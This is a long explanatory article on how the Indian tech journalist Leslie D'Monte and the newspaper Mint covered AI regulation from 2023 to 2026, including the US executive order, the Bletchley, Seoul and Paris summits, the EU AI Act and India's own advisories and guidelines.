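# Leslie D'Monte's reporting on global AI regulation for Indian readers, 2023 to 2026

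## Leslie D'Monte, Mint and India's position on AI rules in 2023

Leslie D'Monte is an Indian journalist who covers technology and science. Until August 2025 he was on the staff of Mint, an English-language business newspaper. In his last years there, Mint's readers had a lot of foreign AI rule-making to keep up with. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England days later to discuss AI safety, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. India had no AI law. Its government told Parliament in April 2023 that it planned none, and the IT minister did not signal that the country might need one until June 2026, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter column for privacy and data protection professionals.

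### Career and book

D'Monte started out as a crime reporter, filing stories on a typewriter. When he left Mint, the paper's podcast devoted an episode to his career, *Three decades of tech journalism* (2025). In it he recalls the days of the technology titles Express Computer, Chip magazine and ZDNet, when the internet was so new in India that a first email address cost ₹15,000. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, was just getting established. He began covering that industry near its beginning, and it is the industry with the most at stake in foreign AI rules.

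Leslie D'Monte has worked in journalism for almost three decades, as a reporter and as an editor, according to *Leslie D'Monte*, by his publisher, Jaico. In 2010-11 he held a Knight Science Journalism fellowship for working science journalists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Knight Science Journalism's *Class of 2011* lists him as a national technology editor in Mumbai. He was Senior Associate Editor at Mint.

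Policy was one of many subjects D'Monte covered. Jaico's biography lists specialities ranging from generative AI and blockchain to genetics, electric vehicles and solar power. Regulation is not on the list, though the biography mentions that he moderates panels on where technology, science and policy meet. In his undated Substack profile, *Leslie D'Monte*, however, he says he covers "AI, deeptech, and digital policy". He is best understood as a technology reporter who began covering regulation because it reached the technologies he wrote about, so his reporting is more likely to explain how a rule affects companies and products than to offer legal analysis.

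D'Monte's book, *AI Rising: India's Artificial Intelligence Growth Story*, came out on 20 June 2023. According to Me and My Bookshelf's *AI Rising* (2023), a blogger's review, he wrote the 272-page book with Jayanth Kolla. The publisher's pitch, in Jaico's *AI Rising*, lists policymakers among the intended readers, along with students, entrepreneurs, executives and investors. The pitch opens with the race that ChatGPT set off between Google and Microsoft, then turns to whether AI will take the reader's job or become self-aware. That opening does not mention law, and the subtitle emphasizes growth. The book appeared four months before the US order and the Bletchley Park meeting, so it cannot assess either.

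### Newspaper, newsletter and podcast

A business paper covers policy in several formats, some of which show more of the writer's judgement than others. In a news report, the claims come from ministers, companies and lawyers, and the reporter's judgement shows mainly in whom he calls and what he puts first. In an explainer, he also has to decide which parts of a foreign law Indian readers need to know about, and eventually say what the law means for India. But neither format really requires him to say whether the law is a good idea.

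The newsletter is freer in tone, and its headlines tend to make an argument. *Mint Tech & AI* is free and comes out twice a week, as *Transformer* on Mondays and *Tech Talk* on Fridays. One issue from early 2026 is about what people should do "when AI starts believing its own fiction". It is hard to tell whose arguments these are, because Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter credits three writers, D'Monte, Jas Bardia and Shouvik Das, and shows the individual issues without bylines.

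The podcast, Mint Techcetra, is looser still. Mint billed it as a weekly conversation about technologies, policies, companies and court decisions, with some science fiction and pop culture. It named the hosts as D'Monte, Das and Deepti Ahuja of HT Smartcast, which produces the show. Colleagues talking for half an hour will give opinions, but the published notes don't separate one host's opinions from another's. The notes for a January 2026 episode on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and its sexually explicit "Spicy Mode" open with a quoted remark that the issue is "respecting the laws of the land", not morality. D'Monte and Das hosted that episode, and Mint doesn't attribute the remark to either of them.

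No signed article by D'Monte on AI regulation has been found, so the podcast is the closest thing to a record of how he handled the subject. It is good evidence of what he chose to discuss, but weaker evidence of what he concluded.

On 8 August 2025, Mint released the episode announcing that D'Monte was leaving both the paper and the podcast. By 19 December he was hosting again, and Mint also names him as a host on 30 December, 13 January and 16 February. The notes to those episodes don't include the terms of his return. The 19 December episode dealt partly with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their training data, risks and design choices. Most disclose very little. The 16 February episode covered new Indian deadlines for removing deepfakes.

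There is less evidence about D'Monte's work on the newsletter. Reletter still listed him as an author in early 2026, and he writes in his own profile that he hosts "podcasts and the Mint newsletter", but an author listing does not establish that he wrote any given issue. The trade site TelecomLive reposted part of the issue on the February 2026 New Delhi AI summit, as *India AI Summit*, without a byline. D'Monte kept a connection with the newsletter after he left the staff, but nothing dated and signed shows how much of it he wrote.

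The 38-minute episode of 30 December 2025 is the best single example of D'Monte on regulation. In it, he and Das look back on 2025 as the year the AI story shifted from breakthroughs to governance. Part of their argument is that companies had hurried to install generative AI and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and run into invented answers, broken integrations and incompatible older software, so the question became where AI should be used at all.

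The conversation then turns to India. By Mint's summary, the government had avoided heavy regulation and set limits through content labelling, competition oversight and existing law, while money went into computing chips, data centres and models for Indian languages. "The goal isn't dominance; it's relevance," according to the notes. The episode's proposed test is whether AI works for people outside the big cities who do not own the latest devices. In practice, that means telephone menus, public services and health tools more than chatbots.

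That account is sympathetic to the Indian approach. In it, the right amount of regulation depends on what suits India and its users. It also makes the approach sound more settled than it was in 2023.

### Ways of governing AI

Governments have a handful of instruments for regulating AI, which differ most in what they can force anyone to do. A binding risk-based law imposes duties on private companies that get stricter as the possible harm grows, and regulators can punish companies that don't comply. The standard example is the EU AI Act, which the European Commission calls the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Commission says the Act aims to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the duties also depend on a company's role, so a company that develops a system has different duties from one that uses, imports or distributes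 it.

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It binds those agencies, but it can bind companies only where a statute already gives the government authority over them. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI still placed demands on companies. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, list a requirement that large AI developers and cloud providers share safety tests. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) called the order broad but limited because it had no comprehensive federal legislation behind it. A later president can also cancel an order with a signature, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI Under Donald Trump* describes the replacement as putting innovation and national competitiveness ahead of responsible-AI principles.

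Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make to a government about testing or labelling. They are not legally binding, and a company that breaks one mostly risks embarrassment. Light-touch regulation relies on existing laws, guidelines and promises instead of a dedicated AI law, so it can only compel companies to do what older laws on fraud, data or competition already require.

In practice, countries mix these approaches. That November, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, saw three camps forming. The United States, Britain and Japan relied on self-regulation by industry and guiding principles. The EU was moving towards formal legislation, and Canada and Brazil were apparently doing the same. China was writing precise, binding rules for one AI technology at a time. This grouping was useful but already a little too neat, since the US, which Carnegie placed in the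 self-regulation camp, had just ordered the largest developers to report to the government. India, which Carnegie expected to become the third-largest AI economy soon, had not yet taken a stance and was in none of the camps.

### What the Indian government said in 2023

India took two positions on AI rules in 2023. In April the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". That summer, Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay explained this position in economic terms, saying the government wanted an enabling, pro-innovation environment that might make India a world leader in AI.

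Yet the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had also put out a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed successor to India's Information Technology Act of 2000. The blueprint referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", using the European Union's terminology.

Observers interpret this differently. Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, saw a swing between extremes, from no regulation in April to a "risk-based, no-harm" approach two months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a government that had oscillated since 2022 between a hands-off and a more interventionist approach, causing some confusion. It dates the blueprint to around the same time as the statement to Parliament, which would mean the government was holding two positions at once more than changing its mind.

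The two positions can almost be reconciled. A minister can truthfully deny planning an AI law while officials draft a general digital law that includes a passage on AI, and a rule confined to high-risk systems would leave most of the industry alone. But the second half of the April sentence disclaimed any intention of regulating AI's growth at all, which is inconsistent with even a limited rule. A company planning in mid-2023 could therefore find official support whether it expected AI rules or not.

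Mehra argued that India should not hurry to regulate AI, because a comprehensive law passed quickly would soon be out of date. The argument has some force for a technology that was changing every few months, and it was convenient for a government that had not made up its mind. It is weaker against the blueprint's idea of regulating high-risk AI, because a rule on automated loan decisions, for example, depends on the use and can outlast any particular model.

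In autumn 2023, Mint published arguments both for acting on AI policy now and for caution about regulation. *Policy need not wait for consensus on AGI* (2023), published on 17 October, starts from the dispute over whether machines will soon match human thinking (AGI, or artificial general intelligence). It then turns to problems that do not depend on the answer, including models' potential to plagiarise, show bias, replace routine jobs and threaten privacy. Researchers understand the arithmetic of each artificial neuron but struggle to connect it with what the whole system does, which makes failures hard to diagnose and a model's safety hard to certify. *Global AI policymakers may need a hubris check* (2023), published three weeks later, warns governments against "snappy regulation" of something so complex. Both pieces circulate without a byline, so they show what Mint was publishing but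 cannot be treated as D'Monte's opinions.

India held the 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and that year's ministerial declaration reflects the same pro-innovation approach, while taking the risks into account. The government was also about to host an international conference on trust in AI and its adoption. GZERO Media's *Should India roll the dice on AI regulation?* describes New Delhi as having to choose whether to lead in the growing international effort to regulate AI. Leading would have been awkward for India because it had no settled policy at home.

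### Why foreign rules matter to Indian firms

Readers of a business paper like Mint had a more practical reason to follow AI regulation abroad. Indian technology companies earn much of their money by building and running software for foreign customers, and that work has to comply with the laws of those customers' countries.

Suppose a firm in Pune builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to a bank in Frankfurt. No Indian AI law applies to the tool. Under the EU AI Act, software for screening applicants generally counts as high-risk, which gives the bank duties as its user and the developer heavier ones. The bank will want documentation and test results from the firm before buying the tool. The firm therefore does the compliance work whatever the Indian government decides, and light regulation in India lowers its costs only on what it sells there.

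Selling to several countries makes this worse, because they do not even agree on what AI is. The law firm White & Case points out that the EU, Canada, Britain, Japan and various US states have each adopted or proposed their own definitions, while Israel and China have no comprehensive one. Several of the proposed laws also apply abroad, so more than one can cover the same product. An international business may then have to work to the "highest common denominator" when deciding which of its products count as AI.

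Many Indians also work directly for foreign companies. About 506 companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's biggest listed companies, run operations from India, according to figures IAPP published in 2026. Many do so through global capability centres, in-house offices that handle software, finance or research for the parent company. Nearly 64% of the people who run these centres have responsibilities that now include cybersecurity and AI governance. They report to headquarters in cities such as New York or Munich, and often implement the rules that apply there.

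Charles Assisi made the case to a general audience in *Europe Sets the Rules, India Writes the Code*, a Hindustan Times column of May 2025 (Assisi, 2025). He conceded that most people in India do not care about laws made in Europe, and said he did not blame them. But Indian technology had built its reputation on low cost, quality and speed, and he thought these would no longer be enough for a student then learning to code.

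## The US order, Bletchley Park, the EU AI Act and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

Between the end of October 2023 and the end of May 2024, Indian newsrooms had to explain four sets of foreign AI rules and promises. D'Monte covered one of them, the EU AI Act, on a podcast three days after its final approval. No coverage by him of the US order, the Bletchley Park summit or the Seoul summit has been found. Mint covered the first two in articles that were unsigned or by another reporter.

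### The US order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. *Decoding Biden's Executive Order on AI regulation*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, lists national security, consumer protection, labour markets, privacy and civil rights among the order's subjects. Most of the order instructed federal agencies to conduct studies or write guidance.

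The part that applied to private developers was much narrower, covering general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security in the wrong hands. A company training one had to tell the government about the training run, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of it. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training, or a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, so in practice this threshold applied to future models.

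Biden could impose the reporting duty because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. But the Act did not let him turn the duty into a licensing system, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model without breaching the order.

No Indian company was close to the threshold, but one provision might still have affected Indian labs that rented chips from American cloud companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required those companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

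Indian coverage focused more on the order as a template. *US executive order on AI to influence global policies* (Singal, 2023) reported experts' view that countries like India might use the American standards as a benchmark. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump revoked the order, the Carnegie Endowment described India as having looked to it as a model.

### Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 is a non-binding statement by governments. India and 27 other countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the European Union. It mainly concerns "frontier" AI, which it defines in terms of "highly capable general-purpose AI models", as quoted in Whittaker's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*. To qualify, a model must match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances.

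According to the declaration, such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* lists the declaration's three areas of concern as cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and reports that some people wanted a more specific text. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the passage giving frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. He pointed out that these developers are mostly rich technology companies, together with their home governments.

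Whittaker also found in the text an urgent need to regulate AI, but this is an overstatement. The signatories saw an urgent need to understand the risks and the actions that might address them, and they accepted that countries' approaches might differ, so India could sign without changing anything at home.

Shouvik Das, D'Monte's colleague and later his co-host, wrote Mint's news report, *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit* (Das, 2023). He reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, wanted to build on the declaration the next month, when India was hosting the summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum. The minister was stressing AI's benefits, with which the declaration begins, although his government had also just signed its warning about catastrophe.

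An unsigned piece in Mint was less enthusiastic about the week's events. It credited governments with pressing companies to build responsible models, but complained that phrases such as "world leader in AI safety" sounded like one-upmanship. In their own publicity, the US government had said its order would ensure that America "leads the way", and the UK announced a "world-first agreement" two days later.

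The complaint is fair when applied to the press releases, but it doesn't address the more important question of whether reporting test results is a good idea. The piece also explained "frontier AI" as jargon for big foundational models like GPT-4. This was a helpful explanation for a newspaper in 2023, but it leaves out that the standard moves, and that GPT-4 itself would soon drop out of the category.

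### The EU AI Act

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the EU AI Act in December 2023. Parliament adopted it the following March, ministers gave final approval on 21 May 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. Most of its duties were to start two years after that, though *World's Biggest AI Rulebook Is Already Being Rewritten* (Rai, 2026) describes a later agreement to delay major deadlines.

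The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. The top tier is banned outright and includes manipulative systems, social scoring of citizens and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to IndusLaw, an Indian law firm. High-risk uses are legal but heavily regulated. Mondaq's *Europe's Artificial Intelligence Act* says these include systems that could significantly affect people's safety or rights in areas such as healthcare, law enforcement and employment. The next tier covers chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other software has no new duties.

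General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can write poems and rank job applicants, so lawmakers gave them separate rules. According to CSET's *The EU AI Act* (2023), the December deal requires every developer of such a model to be open about its development, testing, energy use and training data. Models thought to pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks on the scale of the whole EU market, also need evaluations, risk management and incident reports. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers models that were too small for the US order.

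According to EY (2024), fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules. The corresponding fixed ceilings are €35 million and €15 million. Creative First, an Indian site for the creative industries, converted the €35 million to more than ₹300 crore (₹3 billion) and told readers that the greater of the fixed amount and the percentage applies. This is correct for large companies, but the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized ones.

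The EU AI Act applies to a developer anywhere that puts its system on the EU market. It also applies when the system stays outside the EU but someone uses its output there. A team in Bengaluru that uses AI to screen applications for its German parent company can therefore fall under the Act even if the software never leaves India.

D'Monte took up the EU AI Act on AI Rising, a Mint podcast that predates Techcetra. He hosted it with Jayanth Kolla, his co-author on the book *AI Rising*. Their guest on 24 May 2024 was Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese member of the European Parliament. According to its published notes, the 36-minute episode, AI Rising's *EU Greenlights AI Act* (2024), covers the Act, "its implications, its extent, and other big developments". The other developments were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's announcements at its annual conference.

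The notes mention only the risk-based approach from the Act's contents. They don't mention general-purpose models, fines or India, although "extent" may well refer to the Act's reach abroad. They include no view of the law from D'Monte or Cutajar. The only opinion in the notes is Kolla's, about Google using its existing products to distribute AI.

The wording of the podcast notes is close to that of the EU's press release of 21 May, which also explained that the rules are stricter where the risk of harm to society is higher. But the release said only that the law "can set a global standard", while the notes say it "sets a global benchmark". It was not yet clear whether other countries would copy the Act, which was probably the most interesting question for an Indian listener. The notes also credit the approval to the European Council, the body of national leaders, instead of the Council of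 the EU, where ministers sit. The Carnegie Endowment made the same mistake in its digest. D'Monte may not have written the notes, so these faults may not be his.

The guest was a member of the parliament that passed the law, so she was a good choice to explain what lawmakers intended, but a less obvious one to discuss the costs to an exporter in Pune. The notes do not mention an Indian company or lawyer who might have raised those costs.

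Print coverage from a few months earlier got details wrong. AchiverAI's *Stronger, scarier* (2024) is an unsigned repost of what appears to be a Mint guide to the year ahead. It describes the EU as having "presented" a draft Act on 8 December, when the draft was more than two years old and the news was the deal on it. It credits all the G7 countries with draft AI regulations, although the British and Japanese governments had not proposed an AI law. It calls India's data protection law a bill, although Parliament had passed it the previous August. It also predicts that the Digital India Act will come soon and include rules for AI.

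### Seoul

At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, but no Indian company. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. In the framework, the company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would test for that risk, and commit not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

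The Seoul commitments were more concrete than anything in the Bletchley text, and on paper they went further than the US order, which never required a company to hold a model back. Their weakness is that each company sets its own risk threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it.

Ten governments and the EU also agreed to link up their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. India was not one of the ten, but it joined a broader ministerial statement. That August, the Carnegie Endowment cited this and India's signature at Bletchley in urging the government to set up its own institute. Carnegie also made an argument well suited to a government that disliked AI laws. It thought Indian industry would probably support an institute, because national expertise in testing could help counteract burdensome regulation and make it easier to sell across borders.

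The notes to 20 episodes of Mint's *AI Rising Podcast*, from spring 2024 to early 2025, do not mention Seoul. The Cutajar episode came out two days after the Seoul summit ended, and the next one was about Microsoft's new AI computers. The notes are only a few sentences each, so the hosts may have mentioned the summit in passing.

When regulation comes up in the episodes, it is usually as a condition of doing business. The head of a Malaysian data company talks about the difficulty of working across Southeast Asia's fragmented rules, and in another episode the hosts discuss how regulation in Latin America is helping financial technology. D'Monte's own clearest intervention is his response to newspaper reports that a South Korean council's robot had killed itself. He points out that the robot was not sentient and that its manufacturer had described a malfunction. The hosts then discuss whether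 robots have rights.

### A CV-screening tool under the four texts

The invented firm in Pune, which is the writer's own example and not D'Monte's, sells a bank in Frankfurt a tool for ranking job applicants. It has 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million. It built the tool by further training an existing language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on a million CVs. In this example, the Act applies in full, on the terms adopted in 2024.

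Under the EU AI Act, the firm is the tool's "provider" and the bank its "deployer". The Act's exemption for minor clerical tasks does not spare the tool from the high-risk rules, because it profiles people. Before the sale, the firm has to:

- identify the risks to applicants and reduce them, and check its training data for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the bank;
- build the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee and overrule it;
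- test its accuracy and security;
- assess its own compliance, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database;
- appoint a representative inside the EU.

The Act relies on the provider's self-assessment for hiring software, so no official has to approve the tool first. A small firm that is unsure can try the product in a regulatory sandbox, which EY describes as a safe environment for testing compliance. The bank must also assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its staff representatives and the applicants that it is using AI.

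If the firm breaks these rules, the maximum fine is €600,000, which is 3% of its turnover and lower than the fixed ceiling of €15 million. If it then added a feature that guesses applicants' moods from video interviews, that would probably count as emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited, and the maximum fine would rise to €1.4 million.

The US order would require nothing of the firm. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). At 1,000 tokens per CV, the further training would take 6 × 7 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The US threshold is more than two million times higher. If the firm later sold to a company with US government contracts, the order might affect it indirectly, because Biden also told the Labor Department to write guidance for contractors on discrimination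 in AI hiring.

Neither summit text would add a duty for an ordinary Indian software exporter. The Bletchley Declaration is an agreement between governments and deals mainly with far more powerful models, while the Seoul commitments apply only to the companies that signed them. Of the four events, only the one D'Monte chose for an episode changed what such an exporter had to do.

His podcast had discussed AI in hiring before. The first season ended with Carin-Isabel Knoop of Harvard Business School, who described how recruiters and candidates both use algorithms to produce picture-perfect profiles and end up distrusting each other. According to Mint, the hosts and Knoop discussed regulations and policies but wondered whether the answer lay more in understanding human behaviour than in technology.

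### MeitY's advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told all online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to label such models. This was much stricter than the ministry's statements of the previous year had suggested. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* connects the move to a row over Google's Gemini chatbot, which had given an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The move also built on a December advisory about deepfakes. Platforms had 15 days to comply. According to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*, developers might have had to demonstrate their products or put them through a stress test.

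IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that such advisories are not binding under Indian law. But platforms could not simply ignore this one, because the ministry presented it as part of the due diligence that protects them from liability for what users post. Taken literally, it was also stricter than the EU AI Act, which lets developers release most models without permission.

Start-ups protested that the rule was backward-looking and would hold back Indian AI. By Monday the minister was saying it was aimed only at "significant" platforms, without making clear which those were, according to The Morning Context's *Amid backlash, govt says AI advisory won't apply to startups* (2024). On 15 March, a day before the deadline, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirement for permission. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on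 deployment of AI models* attributes the change to ambiguities in the first version.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the episode as evidence of the government's agility. The government did correct itself quickly, but a company that took the first advisory seriously had spent two weeks preparing to ask for permission it no longer needed, with no published test of what counted as unreliable. A slower process with a public draft would have drawn the same objections before anyone had to act on the advisory.

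No comment by D'Monte on the advisory has been found. AI Rising's second season opened at least a month later, during India's general election, with an episode whose title refers to Modi's warning about deepfakes. The episode's notes cover deepfakes in the campaign, an AI-piloted F-16 and Meta's latest models, but not the advisory.

### Arguments about an Indian law

D'Monte does not appear to have argued for or against an Indian AI law in these months, though other writers did, in Mint and elsewhere.

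Mint's *How to govern the AI industry must be accorded high priority*, a column republished by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, questions why big AI companies are asking for regulation. They tell governments how dangerous their products are, but they have not stopped developing them, as they could if they really believed this. The columnist thinks it is reasonable to suspect that they partly want rules that keep new competitors out, and compares this to the fear and doubt that established telephone companies spread twenty years earlier. The columnist still wants governments to take AI seriously, but without letting the incumbents write the rules.

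The second premise is the weak one. A company can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and still see no point in stopping alone, since its rivals would carry on. Such a company would ask for rules that bind everybody. The 2023 and 2024 rules on the most powerful models also fell mainly on the incumbents, because the computing thresholds left out smaller developers.

On the other side, MediaNama's *From Brussels to New Delhi* (2024) saw the EU AI Act as a chance for India to learn from Europe's experience when shaping its own policy. A year later, Policy Circle's *EU's AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* made the case more fully. It argued that algorithms would decide who gets loans, jobs and benefits, and that because the harm they can do depends on how they are used, the duties should too. Europe had already worked out a model for this, it said, so India should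 require inventories of AI systems, conformity checks and audit trails before letting algorithms make those decisions.

The difficulty with this is cost, and the Mint columnist's worry about newcomers applies more strongly here than to rules for frontier models, because the high-risk duties have no computing threshold. A firm of 100 people has to produce much the same kinds of documents as a multinational, with far fewer people to write them. Cost is a weaker objection to an Indian law for the Pune exporter, which has to do the work for Frankfurt anyway and could reuse most of it at home if the two sets of rules matched. A start-up that sells only in India would have to pay for all of the work just to meet the Indian rules.

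## From the Paris summit to New Delhi and after, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to developing AI models. Lawfare attributes much of the tension at the Paris summit the next month to these moves, which put the US aim of being a model of innovation at odds with Europe's aim of being a model of regulation. No article or recording by D'Monte on the revocation has been found.

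The order's reporting requirement had not applied to any Indian company. What mattered more to India that month was a rule the Biden administration had published in its last week, limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including India. Trump's officials dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

On 5 February Mint ran *How the World Is Regulating AI as It Grows Bigger* (2025), a comparison of national rules by the news agency AFP. It placed the United States near the "Wild West" end of the range and the EU at the other end. That was a fair description of US federal law, but Colorado and other states had already passed AI laws.

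### Paris

Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The first two summits had "safety" on their agendas and mostly in their names, but this one was called the AI Action Summit. Shrivastava, in *Paris AI Action Summit*, interprets the new name as a shift from theoretical safety concerns to implementation, with discussions of employment, investment, ethics and public interest AI. "Theoretical" somewhat understates the practical commitments made at Seoul, where companies had promised to publish working safety frameworks by the Paris meeting.

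The summit's non-binding statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 60 nations, including India and China, supported it, but the United States and Britain refused to. The British government objected because it wanted more in the text on national security and on how global governance would work, while US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech.

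The new agenda suited India, which had no AI law but did have a programme for widening access to AI. Modi (2025) told the summit that India pooled computing power through a public-private partnership and offered it to start-ups and researchers at an affordable price. He also announced that India would host the next summit. PMO India's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (2025) listed access to AI infrastructure first among the summit's themes and trusted governance last.

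*The Paris summit could help raise our AI game* (2025), an unsigned piece in Mint, argued that a partnership with France would help both countries and keep the United States and China from getting too far ahead in AI. No account by D'Monte of the summit has turned up.

### Research budgets, chips and home-grown models

Mint's podcast episode *What scale of R&D do we need for Indian AI*, which D'Monte hosted with Shouvik Das, probably came out on the day the summit opened. The published notes are about why Indian technology companies spend so little on research, and what that means for a country that wants its own AI. They don't mention Paris or the revoked order.

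Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of India's biggest technology companies, spends 1.1% of its revenue on research, or about $300 million a year. According to the notes, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends 14%, and the difference is due to the Indian industry's history of competing on cost.

Some of the numbers are wrong. The notes give Alphabet's revenue as $300 billion and its research budget as $35 billion, which would be less than 12% of revenue. They also compare TCS's research budget with a $3 billion Microsoft investment in "startups focused on deep-tech R&D", although Microsoft had announced that money mainly for data centres and training in India. The gap would still be enormous with the correct figures. It is less clear that TCS should try to close it, because a company that mainly sells its engineers' time has fewer products for research to improve.

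The argument about chips is stronger. The hosts thought the Indian stock market could fall by 25% if the United States chose not to prioritise India for semiconductor exports. The notes give no source for that figure, but the danger was real enough, since the January export limits were still due to take effect. The hosts argued that India should develop core intellectual property instead of only building on other people's. They made the same case in a July episode when discussing a $12 billion government research fund. "You can only become a product nation if you invest in R&D," according to Mint's *Why Sam Altman wants you to stop blindly trusting ChatGPT* (2025), which doesn't attribute the remark to a particular host.

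Open models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, offer a cheaper route. Mint's *DeepSeek's lean AI and India's AI future* (2025) explained this possibility on 28 January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled OpenAI's at a fraction of the price. The explainer is unsigned in the available copy, so its conclusions can't be credited to D'Monte. It contrasts the $5.58 million that DeepSeek spent on training one model with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI was set to spend in a year on training and running ChatGPT. The two figures cover different kinds of cost, and the smaller one leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

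The people Mint interviewed or quoted disagreed about how India should respond to DeepSeek. Sudarshan Seshadri of the consultancy Tiger Analytics thought it showed that India could build foundation models without American levels of funding. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, wanted India to train its own models instead of reusing open ones, and to make them competitive everywhere, not only in Indian languages. Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation pointed out that researchers could run DeepSeek's model on their own machines without sending data to China. He thought the bigger issue was research funding for India's top institutes.

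In February 2025, D'Monte and Das were closer to Srinivas's position. According to their podcast's notes, Altman's doubts about India's ability to build foundation models had prompted a wave of small language models, and the challenge was to scale them up to compete with the global giants' models. By that December, the podcast's stated goal for India was "relevance" instead of dominance. The notes to a February 2026 episode describe a "strategic pivot" to small models, Indian languages and frugal innovation. The notes don't explain the change, which may reflect what the government was funding as much as any change of mind by the hosts.

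### Matthan's objection and the 2025 guidelines

In January 2025 MeitY published draft guidelines on AI governance for public comment. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who writes a column for Mint, argued that they relied too heavily on principles from richer countries.

D'Monte's podcast resembles this argument in one respect, since its proposed test of Indian AI, whether it works for people outside the big cities, also starts from conditions in India. But nothing of his on the draft's principles has turned up, and in February 2025 he and Das were measuring Indian companies against Alphabet. That comparison doesn't contradict Matthan, because India could imitate Californian research budgets without importing anyone's ethical principles. Matthan was worried about India depending on borrowed rules, while D'Monte and Das were worried about it depending on borrowed technology.

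MeitY then put Matthan on the committee that wrote the final version, the India AI Governance Guidelines, which it released in November 2025. The guidelines rest on seven principles, which the committee called sutras and adapted from a report for India's central bank on AI in finance. The official summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), emphasises "innovation over restraint", which sounds distinctively Indian. The list also includes fairness, accountability and safety, which would fit easily into a European or American document. Matthan's side got an Indian source for the principles, but much of the content stayed the same.

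The guidelines are voluntary. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) criticised the 66-page report for relying largely on industry to regulate itself, and hesitated even to call it a regulatory document. Mint's unsigned *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) was more favourable. It approved of urging companies to build in safety voluntarily, and suggested that the results would show whether India needed a dedicated AI law.

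That is reasonable if somebody collects the results. The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents but can't compel companies to report to it, and those with the worst incidents have the most reason not to. Mint's test could therefore seem to support voluntary rules only because failures went unreported.

By April 2026 the government was setting up the bodies to carry out the guidelines. One is an expert committee on technology and policy, chaired by MeitY's top civil servant. According to IAPP, the committee's work will shape how India regulates AI systems and what companies must do to comply. Its members include academics and representatives of Nasscom and two other industry bodies. This membership gives some support to Sinha's complaint, though a committee drafting technical requirements needs people who build the systems.

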